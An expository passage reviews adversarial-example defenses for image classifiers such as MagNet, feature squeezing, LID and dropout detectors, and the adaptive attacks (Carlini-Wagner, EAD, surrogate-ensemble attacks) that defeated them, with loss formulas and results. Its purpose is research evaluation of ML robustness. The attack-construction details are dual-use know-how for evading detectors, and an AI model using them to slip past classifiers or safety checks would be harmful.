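The last two rows do not depend on any attack. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common and second most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The winner of the vote then cannot change for any image within an $L_2$ distance of

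$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this distance is about 0.64. The defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which is where the small chance of error comes from. Smoothing uses randomness, as MagNet's proposal does, but the attacker may know the network, the noise level and the whole procedure.

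*LipNeXt* (2026) gets a guarantee from a single run of the network, which is designed so that the vector of class scores never moves further than the image does. If the winning class leads by a margin $M$, no perturbation smaller than $M/\sqrt{2}$ in $L_2$ distance can change the answer. The classifier gets 7.3% of clean images wrong, but for 68.6% of test images it gives the right answer and provably has no adversarial example within 0.28, which is a counterexample to the argument as it stands. For comparison, MagNet kept 76.3% accuracy at a slightly smaller limit of 0.25, counting rejections as correct, against an attacker who ignored the defense.

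Such proofs also have limits. The theorems assume exact real numbers, but software uses rounded ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on classifiers with provable robustness, also describes a case in which researchers found exploitable errors in the code of one certified defense.

Making a network robust to white-box attacks also tends to lower its accuracy on clean images and takes a lot of computation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Those in the CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$ category were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. MagNet lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training the network that achieved it took more than $10^{21}$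 arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such networks levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

Meng and Chen were right that white-box defense is very difficult and that MagNet did not achieve it. But they treated such defense as all or nothing, when a defender can protect a large share of images up to a stated distortion.

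The argument also applies to a MagNet that picks its autoencoder at random, which is still an imperfect classifier and so, by step 3, has adversarial examples too. Some images may fool every autoencoder in the collection, and keeping the choice secret doesn't help against those images. Random choice helps only if such images are rare or hard to find, which a general argument about imperfect classifiers can't establish.

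### Borrowing from ciphers

Meng and Chen partly recognize this in their analogy with cryptography. A good cipher, they write, is secure because it has too many possible keys to try them all and no attack works better than trying them all. They proposed using autoencoders like keys. The defender trains a large collection, and MagNet picks from it at random for every session, test set or even image. Only the pick has to stay secret, which is at least in the spirit of Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public.

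Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker could neither predict which parameters the defender would use nor feasibly fool all the possible defenses at once. A random number generator satisfies the first assumption. The second is the counterpart of the assumption in cryptography that no attack is better than trying all the keys, and it is much harder to justify because adversarial examples transfer. A message encrypted under one key is normally gibberish under another, but two autoencoders trained on the same photographs do nearly the same thing. Meng and Chen knew that their defense depended on limiting transfer between autoencoders, and they offered a training method and an experiment rather than a theoretical argument.

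### Training autoencoders to differ

The method trains $n$ autoencoders together on the loss

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), m(x)\big), \qquad m(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and $m(x)$ is the average of all the reconstructions. The first sum is the usual penalty for poor reconstruction. The second is a reward for reconstructions that differ from the average, and $\alpha$ sets its size. A larger $\alpha$ gives more diverse autoencoders and worse reconstructions.

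The reward is weaker than it looks. Expanding the squares, which the paper does not do, gives an equivalent form:

$$L(x) = n \cdot \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, m(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), m(x)\big)$$

The first term is now the error that the autoencoders share, and the second is their disagreement. Meng and Chen used $\alpha = 0.2$, so disagreement still raises the loss, but at 80% of the normal rate. The loss is lowest when all eight autoencoders copy the image perfectly and therefore behave identically. Real autoencoders make mistakes, and the loss penalizes them slightly less for making different mistakes than for making the same ones.

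The loss is also at best an indirect measure of whether adversarial examples transfer between autoencoders, which the defense needs to prevent, because it compares reconstructions of normal images. Two autoencoders could blur a photograph in visibly different ways and still let the same perturbation through.

### The experiment with eight autoencoders

Meng and Chen tried this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders of the same architecture. They trained each separately for three epochs on ordinary reconstruction error, then all eight together for ten epochs on the diversity loss. At test time, MagNet picked one of the eight at random as its reformer. Accuracy on clean images was 89.0%, compared with 90.6% for the classifier alone. They did not report results for autoencoders trained without the diversity term, so it's impossible to tell whether the term had any effect beyond that of random starting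 values.

The attack was Carlini-Wagner. As published, it handles a single network, and MagNet's detectors make separate decisions, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and kept only the reformer. They also set the confidence $\kappa$ to 0, because they thought using high-confidence examples would be unfair without the detectors.

They made a set of adversarial examples against each autoencoder in turn, with the classifier behind it, and tested every set on all eight. These are the results for the examples made against autoencoder A:

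| Reformer used at test time | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 92.3% | 81.1% |

The other seven sets followed the same pattern. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when the attacker and MagNet used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they used different ones. When MagNet picked its autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%. The paper's introduction summarizes this as an improvement from 0 under white-box attack to 80% under grey-box attack.

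Oddly, the mismatched accuracies are higher than the 89.0% on clean images, even though this time there was no detector to add rejections to the score. This is probably because the attack used only images that the system had already classified correctly, although the paper doesn't say so.

### What the 81% consists of

The average accuracy over B to H is 92.7%. MagNet picks one of these seven with probability 7/8, and picks A, where accuracy is zero, with probability 1/8:

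$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0\% + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.7\% = 81.1\%$$

This is exactly the reported figure, so the random row adds no information to the other eight. The figure also depends on the number of autoencoders. At the same rate of transfer, two autoencoders would have given 46% and a hundred 92%.

An accuracy of 81% normally suggests that about a fifth of the images are vulnerable. Here, nearly every image is vulnerable one time in eight, which is a different situation if the attacker can try again. Meng and Chen did not calculate what happens then, but it follows from their numbers. Suppose MagNet draws a new reformer for every input, and the attacker submits the same image, made against A, ten times. The chance that MagNet uses A at least once is

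$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 74\%$$

Keeping one reformer for a whole session, as the slides suggest, doesn't help against an attacker who has all eight autoencoders. The attacker can make eight versions of the image, one against each autoencoder, and submit them all. One of them will have been made against the autoencoder in use, and such examples succeeded almost every time.

How much this matters depends on the application. The slides mention user authentication, where a system might lock an account after three failures. Three attempts would succeed about 33% of the time with a fresh draw for each, and 37.5% with one draw per session. That is much better than no defense but far weaker than a cryptographic key, since eight equally likely choices amount to a three-bit key and modern ciphers commonly use 128 bits or more. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's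 search with almost no extra work for the defender, whereas doubling the search here means training twice as many autoencoders.

### The attacks that the experiment left out

All of this assumes that the attacker goes through the autoencoders one at a time. Someone who knows that MagNet picks at random has a more obvious plan, which is to look for one image that fools all eight:

$$\text{minimize } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{i=1}^{8} \ell\big(ae_i(x')\big)$$

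Here $\ell$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss, computed on the classifier's logits for the reformed image. If the search succeeds at low distortion, the random choice of autoencoder gives no protection. Meng and Chen did not run this attack. Their second assumption is that it isn't feasible, but the experiment shows only that an image made for one autoencoder rarely works on another. A single image that works on all of them could still exist.

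The idea was not new either. Carlini and Wagner point out that adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker builds them to fool several local models at once, and they cite a 2016 study of this effect that Meng and Chen also cite.

The confidence setting also favored the defense. Examples made at $\kappa = 0$ have barely crossed into the wrong class, so one would expect low transfer even between very similar autoencoders. Higher-confidence examples might have transferred, but the detectors might then have caught them. Testing this would require an attack that tries to fool the reformer and the detectors together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, from the same month as MagNet, contains attacks of this kind on other detectors.

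The attacker in the experiment fits neither the paper's definition of a grey-box attacker nor the slides' version. The attacker had the exact parameters of one autoencoder, which the paper's definition does not allow, but did not use the other seven, which the slides' version would have provided. In effect, the attack was adaptive against a MagNet with a single reformer but oblivious to the random choice that the experiment was meant to test.

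An attacker who fits the paper's definition knows the architecture, training data and training procedure of the defender's autoencoders, but does not have the trained autoencoders themselves. Such an attacker would naturally train copies, attack those and hope that the adversarial examples transfer. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security first run this test on their own defense. Meng and Chen had not run it on MagNet, and Carlini and Wagner did so in November 2017.

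## What broke MagNet, and how much did the attacker have to know?

Two teams broke MagNet under very different assumptions about what the attacker knew. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker who knew MagNet's design and trained copies of it. In May 2018, Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know MagNet existed and ran a different attack on the undefended classifier. Most of the resulting images still got past MagNet.

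### Practicing on 32 copies

Carlini and Wagner played both sides. As the defender they trained 16 autoencoders, and as the attacker they trained another 32. The attacker had the target classifier but not the defender's 16 autoencoders, so they looked for an image that would get past all 32 copies and hoped that it would also work on the real ones. Meng and Chen's own grey-box experiment had attacked one autoencoder at a time and left the detectors out. This attack includes them:

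$$\text{minimize } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + c_2\,\ell_{\text{det}}(x')$$

$$\ell_{\text{class}}(x') = \sum_{j} \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{det}}(x') = \sum_{j} \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big)$$

$R_j(x')$ is the image after copy $j$ has reformed it, and $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss summed over the copies. $D_j$ is the score that local detector $j$ gives the image, such as its reconstruction error, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold. A detector that accepts the image adds nothing to $\ell_{\text{det}}$. The attack finds the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ together by binary search.

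An image that barely satisfies the copies might fail on the real system, so Carlini and Wagner held the attack to stricter conditions. Their local detectors rejected 1% of normal validation images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%, so an image that just passed the local detectors should pass the real ones comfortably. They also set $\kappa$ to 1, so every copy had to score the wrong class highest by a clear margin. The attack took 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They did not tune any of these settings and expected that tuning would reduce the distortion.

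They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each image. The attack succeeded on 99% of the MNIST images and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images. In Meng and Chen's experiment, only about 7% of the examples made against one autoencoder had worked on another. An image that fools 32 autoencoders has to exploit a weakness they share rather than the quirks of one, and the defender's autoencoders evidently had the same weakness.

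Carlini and Wagner do not say whether they trained the defender's autoencoders with Meng and Chen's diversity loss. This may not have mattered much, because at the published setting that loss still penalizes disagreement among the autoencoders.

The CIFAR-10 result is less certain than the MNIST one because Carlini and Wagner had to write the CIFAR-10 version of the defense themselves. They also give the defender's false-alarm rate as 0.1% without distinguishing the datasets, whereas Meng and Chen allowed 0.5% and 1% on CIFAR-10. If Carlini and Wagner used 0.1% on CIFAR-10 too, their detectors were more lenient than the originals.

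*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) supports the CIFAR-10 result with another adaptive attack. The MagNet it tested followed the released code, and the attacker added the autoencoder's reconstruction distance to the loss. Targeted attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images succeeded 90.1% of the time. But the attacker did worse against the MNIST version when starting from images that were not digits. In that case, MagNet's detectors worked as Meng and Chen intended. The reconstruction distance stayed at around ten times MagNet's threshold, and even the adaptive attack had trouble reducing it while also producing the wrong label.

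### Was the increase in distortion slight?

Getting past MagNet required larger changes than fooling the bare classifier. Carlini and Wagner called the increase "slight". In the same paper they broke two other defenses, and they summarized the increase for all three as about 30%. Their measurements vary much more than this suggests:

| Defense | Dataset | Mean $L_2$ distortion, undefended | Mean $L_2$ distortion, defended | Increase |
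|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| "Efficient Defenses" | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 26% |
| "Efficient Defenses" | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 20% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

"Slight" is a reasonable description of what a person would see, because the 50% increase on CIFAR-10 started from a very small distortion. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.30 would shift every pixel value by about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.45 would shift it by about 2.1. On MNIST, the shift would grow from about 15 levels to about 20.

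The choice of classifier mattered at least as much as the defense. Fooling the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in the "Efficient Defenses" test took a mean distortion of 0.56, more than it took to fool the other classifier with MagNet in front of it.

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* changes the classifier itself, adding Gaussian noise to the training images and using an activation function that cannot exceed 1. The paper did not claim perfect security, but it did claim that successful attacks would be visible. Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the code, so they rebuilt the defense from its description. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time on the defended network, with changes no easier to see than on an undefended one. Training noise accounted for nearly all of the added distortion. On MNIST, noise alone raised the mean distortion to 2.66, slightly above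 the 2.58 of the full defense.

APE-GAN is closer to MagNet because it uses a network $G$ to clean each image before classification. It trains $G$ on FGSM examples as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to distinguish $G$'s output from real images. Carlini and Wagner replaced $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$ in their usual loss and again succeeded every time. They also found that cleaning increased the mean distance between the adversarial images and the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. (These distances are larger than those in the table, and the paper does not explain why.) The attack had made $G$ amplify the changes to the image, so faint lines in an attacked digit became more pronounced after cleaning.

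Both of these attacks used the defense's exact parameters. The attack on MagNet used only a copy, so it required less knowledge than the other two.

### Changing the attack's idea of a small change

Lu and colleagues went back to the oblivious setting of MagNet's main experiment and replaced the Carlini-Wagner attack with the elastic-net attack, EAD. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had introduced it without MagNet in mind. It adds an $L_1$ penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

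$$\text{minimize } c\cdot \ell(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^p$$

Here $p$ is the number of pixel values and $\ell$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack.

The $L_2$ penalty for changing a pixel by 0.01 is only 0.0001, so the attack can alter many pixels slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the $L_1$ term adds another 0.001, ten times the $L_2$ amount. For a change of 0.5, the $L_2$ penalty is already 0.25, and the $L_1$ term increases it by only 20%. The attack therefore drops the small changes and concentrates on the pixels that matter most.

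The absolute value has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. Chen and colleagues first tried the tanh substitution from the Carlini-Wagner attack and found that changing $\beta$ then had almost no effect on the distortion. They switched to a method that takes a normal gradient step on everything except the $L_1$ term and then adjusts each pixel separately. If the original pixel is $x_i$ and the gradient step proposes $z_i$, the new value is

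$$S_\beta(z)_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\, 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\, 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a pixel starts at 0.50. If the gradient step would move it to 0.58, the change is smaller than $\beta$ and the pixel returns to 0.50. If the step would move it to 0.75, the pixel moves to 0.65.

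Of the successful images it finds, the attack returns the one with either the lowest combined $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalty (the elastic-net rule) or the lowest $L_1$ distortion (the $L_1$ rule).

The resulting perturbations are sparser but larger where they occur. On an undefended MNIST classifier, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average $L_1$ distortion from 22.6 to 13.6 and raised the $L_2$ distortion from 1.95 to 2.40. The examples also transferred better. When Chen and colleagues made examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on one with defensive distillation, EAD succeeded nearly 99% of the time at its best confidence setting, compared with nearly 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

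### EAD against MagNet

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, using many values of $\kappa$. The table shows the best success rate for each attack, where success means that MagNet neither rejected the image nor classified it correctly.

| Attack on the bare classifier | MNIST success | MNIST $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 $L_2$ |
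|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10% | 1.48 | 52% | 0.13 |
| EAD, $\beta = 0.001$, elastic-net rule | 46.2% | 2.17 | 69.2% | 0.24 |
| EAD, $\beta = 0.1$, elastic-net rule | 90.2% | 2.80 | 78.6% | 0.68 |
| EAD, $\beta = 0.1$, $L_1$ rule | 83.8% | 2.92 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

The successful EAD examples had almost twice the $L_2$ distortion of the Carlini-Wagner ones on MNIST, and five to six times as much on CIFAR-10. EAD's larger changes were also of a kind that MagNet handled badly. The Carlini-Wagner attack could not have used the extra distortion by raising $\kappa$, because MagNet's detectors catch more of its examples at high confidence.

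Lu and colleagues also list $L_1$ distortions, but these cannot be right as labeled. The paper lists 0.43 for examples whose $L_2$ distortion is 2.80, and a vector's $L_1$ norm is never smaller than its $L_2$ norm. Chen and colleagues had measured $L_1$ distortions above 13 for MNIST examples with an $L_2$ distortion of 2.4.

Lu and colleagues say that the $L_1$ term makes the examples transfer better by removing unnecessary changes to unimportant pixels. This is plausible, though they did not test it separately. MagNet's weak result against the $L_0$ attack on MNIST was an early hint that concentrated changes were a problem, but Meng and Chen had not tested an $L_1$-based attack.

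Knowing about MagNet still helped the attacker. Carlini and Wagner's attacker chose the wrong label in advance and succeeded at least 99% of the time, with mean $L_2$ distortions of 2.25 and 0.45 on the two datasets. The EAD attacker had the easier goal of causing any wrong label, but succeeded only 80% to 90% of the time and needed more $L_2$ distortion on both datasets. The two teams attacked different classifiers and different copies of MagNet, so the exact differences mean little, but the attacker who knew about MagNet did better on every measure.

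### Could a better MagNet have stopped it?

Dongyu Meng, MagNet's first author, helped Lu and colleagues understand the training procedure and suggested ways to strengthen the defense. Lu and colleagues tried two of these suggestions. One was to add divergence-based detectors to the MNIST version, since Meng and Chen had used them only on CIFAR-10. The other was to increase the number of filters in the autoencoders' hidden layers from 3 to 256.

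| Version of MagNet | Accuracy on clean images | Best EAD success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, divergence detectors added | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| MNIST, 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, default | 83.33% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 filters | 83.40% | 93.7% |

The divergence detectors helped considerably, but they more than doubled the error rate on clean digits, and over half of the EAD examples still got through. The wider autoencoders made MagNet better against the Carlini-Wagner attack and worse against EAD. A wider autoencoder can copy its input more faithfully, and probably also copies more of a concentrated perturbation.

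Lu and colleagues also tested whether training on squared error had made the autoencoders vulnerable to $L_1$ attacks. They trained new autoencoders on absolute error, and EAD still got past them.

*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) added another detector. It estimates how much information the classifier's output on an image shares with its output on the reconstruction, and rejects the image if they share too little. On MNIST at $\kappa = 15$, this raised robust accuracy against EAD from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain against any of the attacks was 3.8 percentage points.

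These success rates come from the best settings the researchers found. An attacker who doesn't know about MagNet cannot find out that $\kappa = 15$ works best against it. Hsu and colleagues report robust accuracy for the default MagNet at each setting, which shows how much a bad guess would weaken the attack. EAD here uses $\beta = 0.1$ and the elastic-net rule.

| $\kappa$ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
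|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 22.5% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| 60 | – | – | 89.6% | 71.7% |
| 80 | – | – | 97.3% | 90.4% |

On MNIST, an uninformed attacker could have chosen almost any $\kappa$ and done well, since every tested value from 5 to 40 got at least two thirds of the images past MagNet. The choice mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where success ranged from about 74% at $\kappa = 10$ to under 10% at $\kappa = 80$. To reach the headline figure of 80% on CIFAR-10, an attacker therefore had to be lucky or able to try several settings on the defended system.

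### Which MagNet did they break?

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published performance, even with Meng's help. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the retrained system's robust accuracy fell as low as 90.0% on MNIST and 48.0% on CIFAR-10, while the original's had stayed above 99% and 80%. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was also less accurate on clean images, at 86.9% compared with the original's 90.6%.

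Nobody has identified the cause. Users of Meng and Chen's code train the autoencoders themselves, so each user ends up with a slightly different defense. The paper also mistakenly gives the last layer of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder one output channel, although a color image needs three, so anyone rebuilding the defense has to depart from the description.

The comparison between EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack is still valid, because both faced the same retrained MagNet. It is less certain that results from Lu and colleagues' system apply to the published one. That inference still looks safe on MNIST, where the retrained system fell about 9 points short of the published one but lost 80 points when the attack was switched to EAD. Slightly better training seems unlikely to have prevented a drop that large.

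On CIFAR-10, by contrast, most of the drop from "above 80%" to 26.8% has nothing to do with the $L_1$ norm. At $\kappa = 20$, the retrained system scored at least 32 points below the published results even without EAD, and switching to EAD lowered its score by another 21. EAD would probably have hurt the original CIFAR-10 system too, but these experiments can't show by how much.

The failed reproduction is itself evidence about MagNet, because anyone using the defense would have had to train it for their own classifier. A careful team did so with advice from MagNet's first author, and their CIFAR-10 defense stopped only about half of the examples from an attack it was supposed to withstand.

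*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which presents a defense that deliberately plants weaknesses in a network as traps for attackers, also tested the released implementation of MagNet. MagNet detected Carlini-Wagner and EAD examples poorly and did better against FGSM and PGD. But these scores measure only detection, so they don't credit MagNet for low-confidence examples that its reformer would have repaired.

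### Other defenses that fell to unaware attackers

Pin-Yu Chen, a co-author of *EAD* and of Lu and colleagues' paper on MagNet, had already taken part in two similar studies in March 2018. In the first, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked the detector from *Feature Squeezing*, which rejects an image if the classifier's answer changes too much when the image is simplified. The detector's original tests had used $\kappa = 10$. At that setting, none of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples and 24% of the EAD examples got past the MNIST detector. At $\kappa = 40$, 87% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and 97% of the EAD examples did.

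On CIFAR-10, EAD was ahead only at the lowest confidence setting. Both attacks reached 78% success at $\kappa = 30$ and 100% at $\kappa = 70$, so raising the confidence was enough to break MagNet, though each test used only 100 images. However, the mean $L_2$ distortion of the Carlini-Wagner examples rose about tenfold between $\kappa = 10$ and $\kappa = 70$. Sharma and Chen judged that the high-confidence EAD images they displayed, which went up to $\kappa = 50$ on CIFAR-10, had little visible distortion.

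Feature squeezing compares only the classifier's answers on the original and simplified images, so an attacker could beat it by raising the existing attack's confidence setting until the wrong answer stayed the same after simplification. MagNet also measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the image. This error grows with the distortion, so the attacker needed a different kind of perturbation to do well against MagNet.

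The other study concerned local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic computed from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbors, as the network's layers represent them:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbor. The researchers who proposed using LID on adversarial examples wanted to characterize them rather than build a defense, but LID distinguished them from normal images very well.

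Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained the LID detector on the same attack and confidence level used in the test, which gave it a considerable advantage. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner examples but only 43% of EAD examples chosen by the elastic-net rule. At $\kappa = 20$, the rates were 43% and 47%, so EAD no longer had an advantage, and it never had much of one on MNIST. Training the detector on a mixture of confidence levels made it worse, with detection rates below 45% for every attack.

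In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, the decline was even steeper. LID's detection rate fell to under 2% when $\kappa$ was raised from 0 to 50, possibly because the detector had not been trained on high-confidence examples.

In a more extreme case from outside this group, Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, attacked AmI, a detector for face-recognition networks whose paper NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected as a spotlight in 2018. AmI makes a second copy of the network in which neurons it considers important have more influence, and rejects any image on which the two networks disagree. Carlini picked a wrong label at random, made a high-confidence example for it using only the original network, and checked whether both networks agreed on that label. If they didn't, he tried again with another example. This succeeded on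 every image within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

Carlini calls this attack "defense-oblivious", and each adversarial example was generated without taking AmI into account. But the attacker needed a median of 25 attempts per image and used the defended system to find out which one had worked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be under 3%. An attacker limited to one attempt would nearly always have failed, although the attack always succeeded when the attacker could keep trying.

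## How did other defenses fare once attackers knew about them?

In the same month that MagNet appeared, Carlini and Wagner tested ten other detectors from seven recent papers. They considered attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector.

Six of the ten defenses did significantly worse than their papers had suggested even against the oblivious attacker. Several of the original tests had used weak attacks, such as FGSM or JSMA (which alters the most influential pixels), and Carlini and Wagner replaced them with their own $L_2$ attack. The first stage of one detector, which looks for unusual statistics in the network's internal layers, had originally caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack, it caught 62% on MNIST and rejected 37% of normal images. Another detector uses the network's last hidden layer to estimate how typical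 an image is, and rejects untypical ones. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

All ten detectors failed against the attacker who had their parameters. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits. Robustness here means how much extra distortion the detector forces on the attacker. A 100% success rate means little by itself, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no distortion limit and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed eventually.

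The simplest of the ten defenses blurs each image by averaging every 3-by-3 block of pixels. Blurring corrected 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. An attacker who didn't know about it could still get through with high-confidence examples, but needed about three times the distortion. An attacker who knew about the blur could treat it as one more layer of the network and attack the combined network, which took no more distortion than fooling the undefended classifier.

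### Detectors that are neural networks

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues detected adversarial images by retraining the classifier with an extra class for them. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for MNIST and trained it on examples from their own attack. It caught 98.5% of new examples made against the undefended network and correctly classified half of the rest, so fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeded.

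The full-knowledge attack ran the same algorithm on the retrained network instead of the original one. It succeeded every time, and the mean $L_2$ distortion rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognize the examples that the attack produced on the original network, but the attack produced different ones on the retrained network.

A similar detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues leaves the classifier alone and trains a separate network to answer "natural" or "adversarial". It caught 98% of the oblivious attacks. Attacking it takes slightly more work because the Carlini-Wagner attack expects a single set of logits. Carlini and Wagner therefore merged the two networks into an imaginary classifier $G$ with one extra class. For the $N$ ordinary classes, $G$ has the same logits as the real classifier. For the extra class, it has

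$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it considers the image adversarial. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector would reject the image. Any image that $G$ puts in the attacker's chosen class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector. The attack again succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

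Keeping the parameters secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of Grosse's system on each half, and used the first copy to attack the second. Examples that must transfer to another network need more distortion even when there is no defense. Between two undefended networks, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.1. With the detector in place, the success rate was the same and the mean distortion was 5.3.

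Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues gave their detector the classifier's internal activations rather than the image. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA. They had difficulty training it to catch their own attack, and their best version caught 81% of those examples while rejecting 28% of normal images. Meng and Chen allowed each of MagNet's detectors to reject at most 1% of normal images on the same dataset, so this detector was already close to useless before anyone tried to evade it. An attacker who knew its parameters defeated it completely. Mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes remained invisible.

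### An adaptive attack that failed at first

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. It runs the classifier $L$ times, with different neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the output probabilities $F_r(x)$ vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

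If every run gives the same output, $U(x)$ is zero. The detector rejects the image if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, because random changes to the network should affect its output more on an adversarial image than on a normal one. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with fewer than 1% false alarms. When the attacker was oblivious, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

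Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector with the method that had worked on Gong's, replacing $Z_D(x) + 1$ with $1 + U(x) - \tau$. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there could have honestly reported that it caught most attacks by someone who knew everything about it.

The fault was in the attack. $U(x)$ depends on probabilities, which vary too widely for any single value of the constant $c$ to work. Carlini and Wagner therefore stopped trying to minimize $U(x)$ directly. They drew $K$ fixed networks, each with a particular set of neurons switched off, and looked for an image that all of them put in the target class:

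$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If enough fixed networks assign an input to the same wrong class, a new random one probably will too, and $U(x)$ will be small even though the attacker never computed it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Six months later, the same idea worked against MagNet's secret autoencoders.

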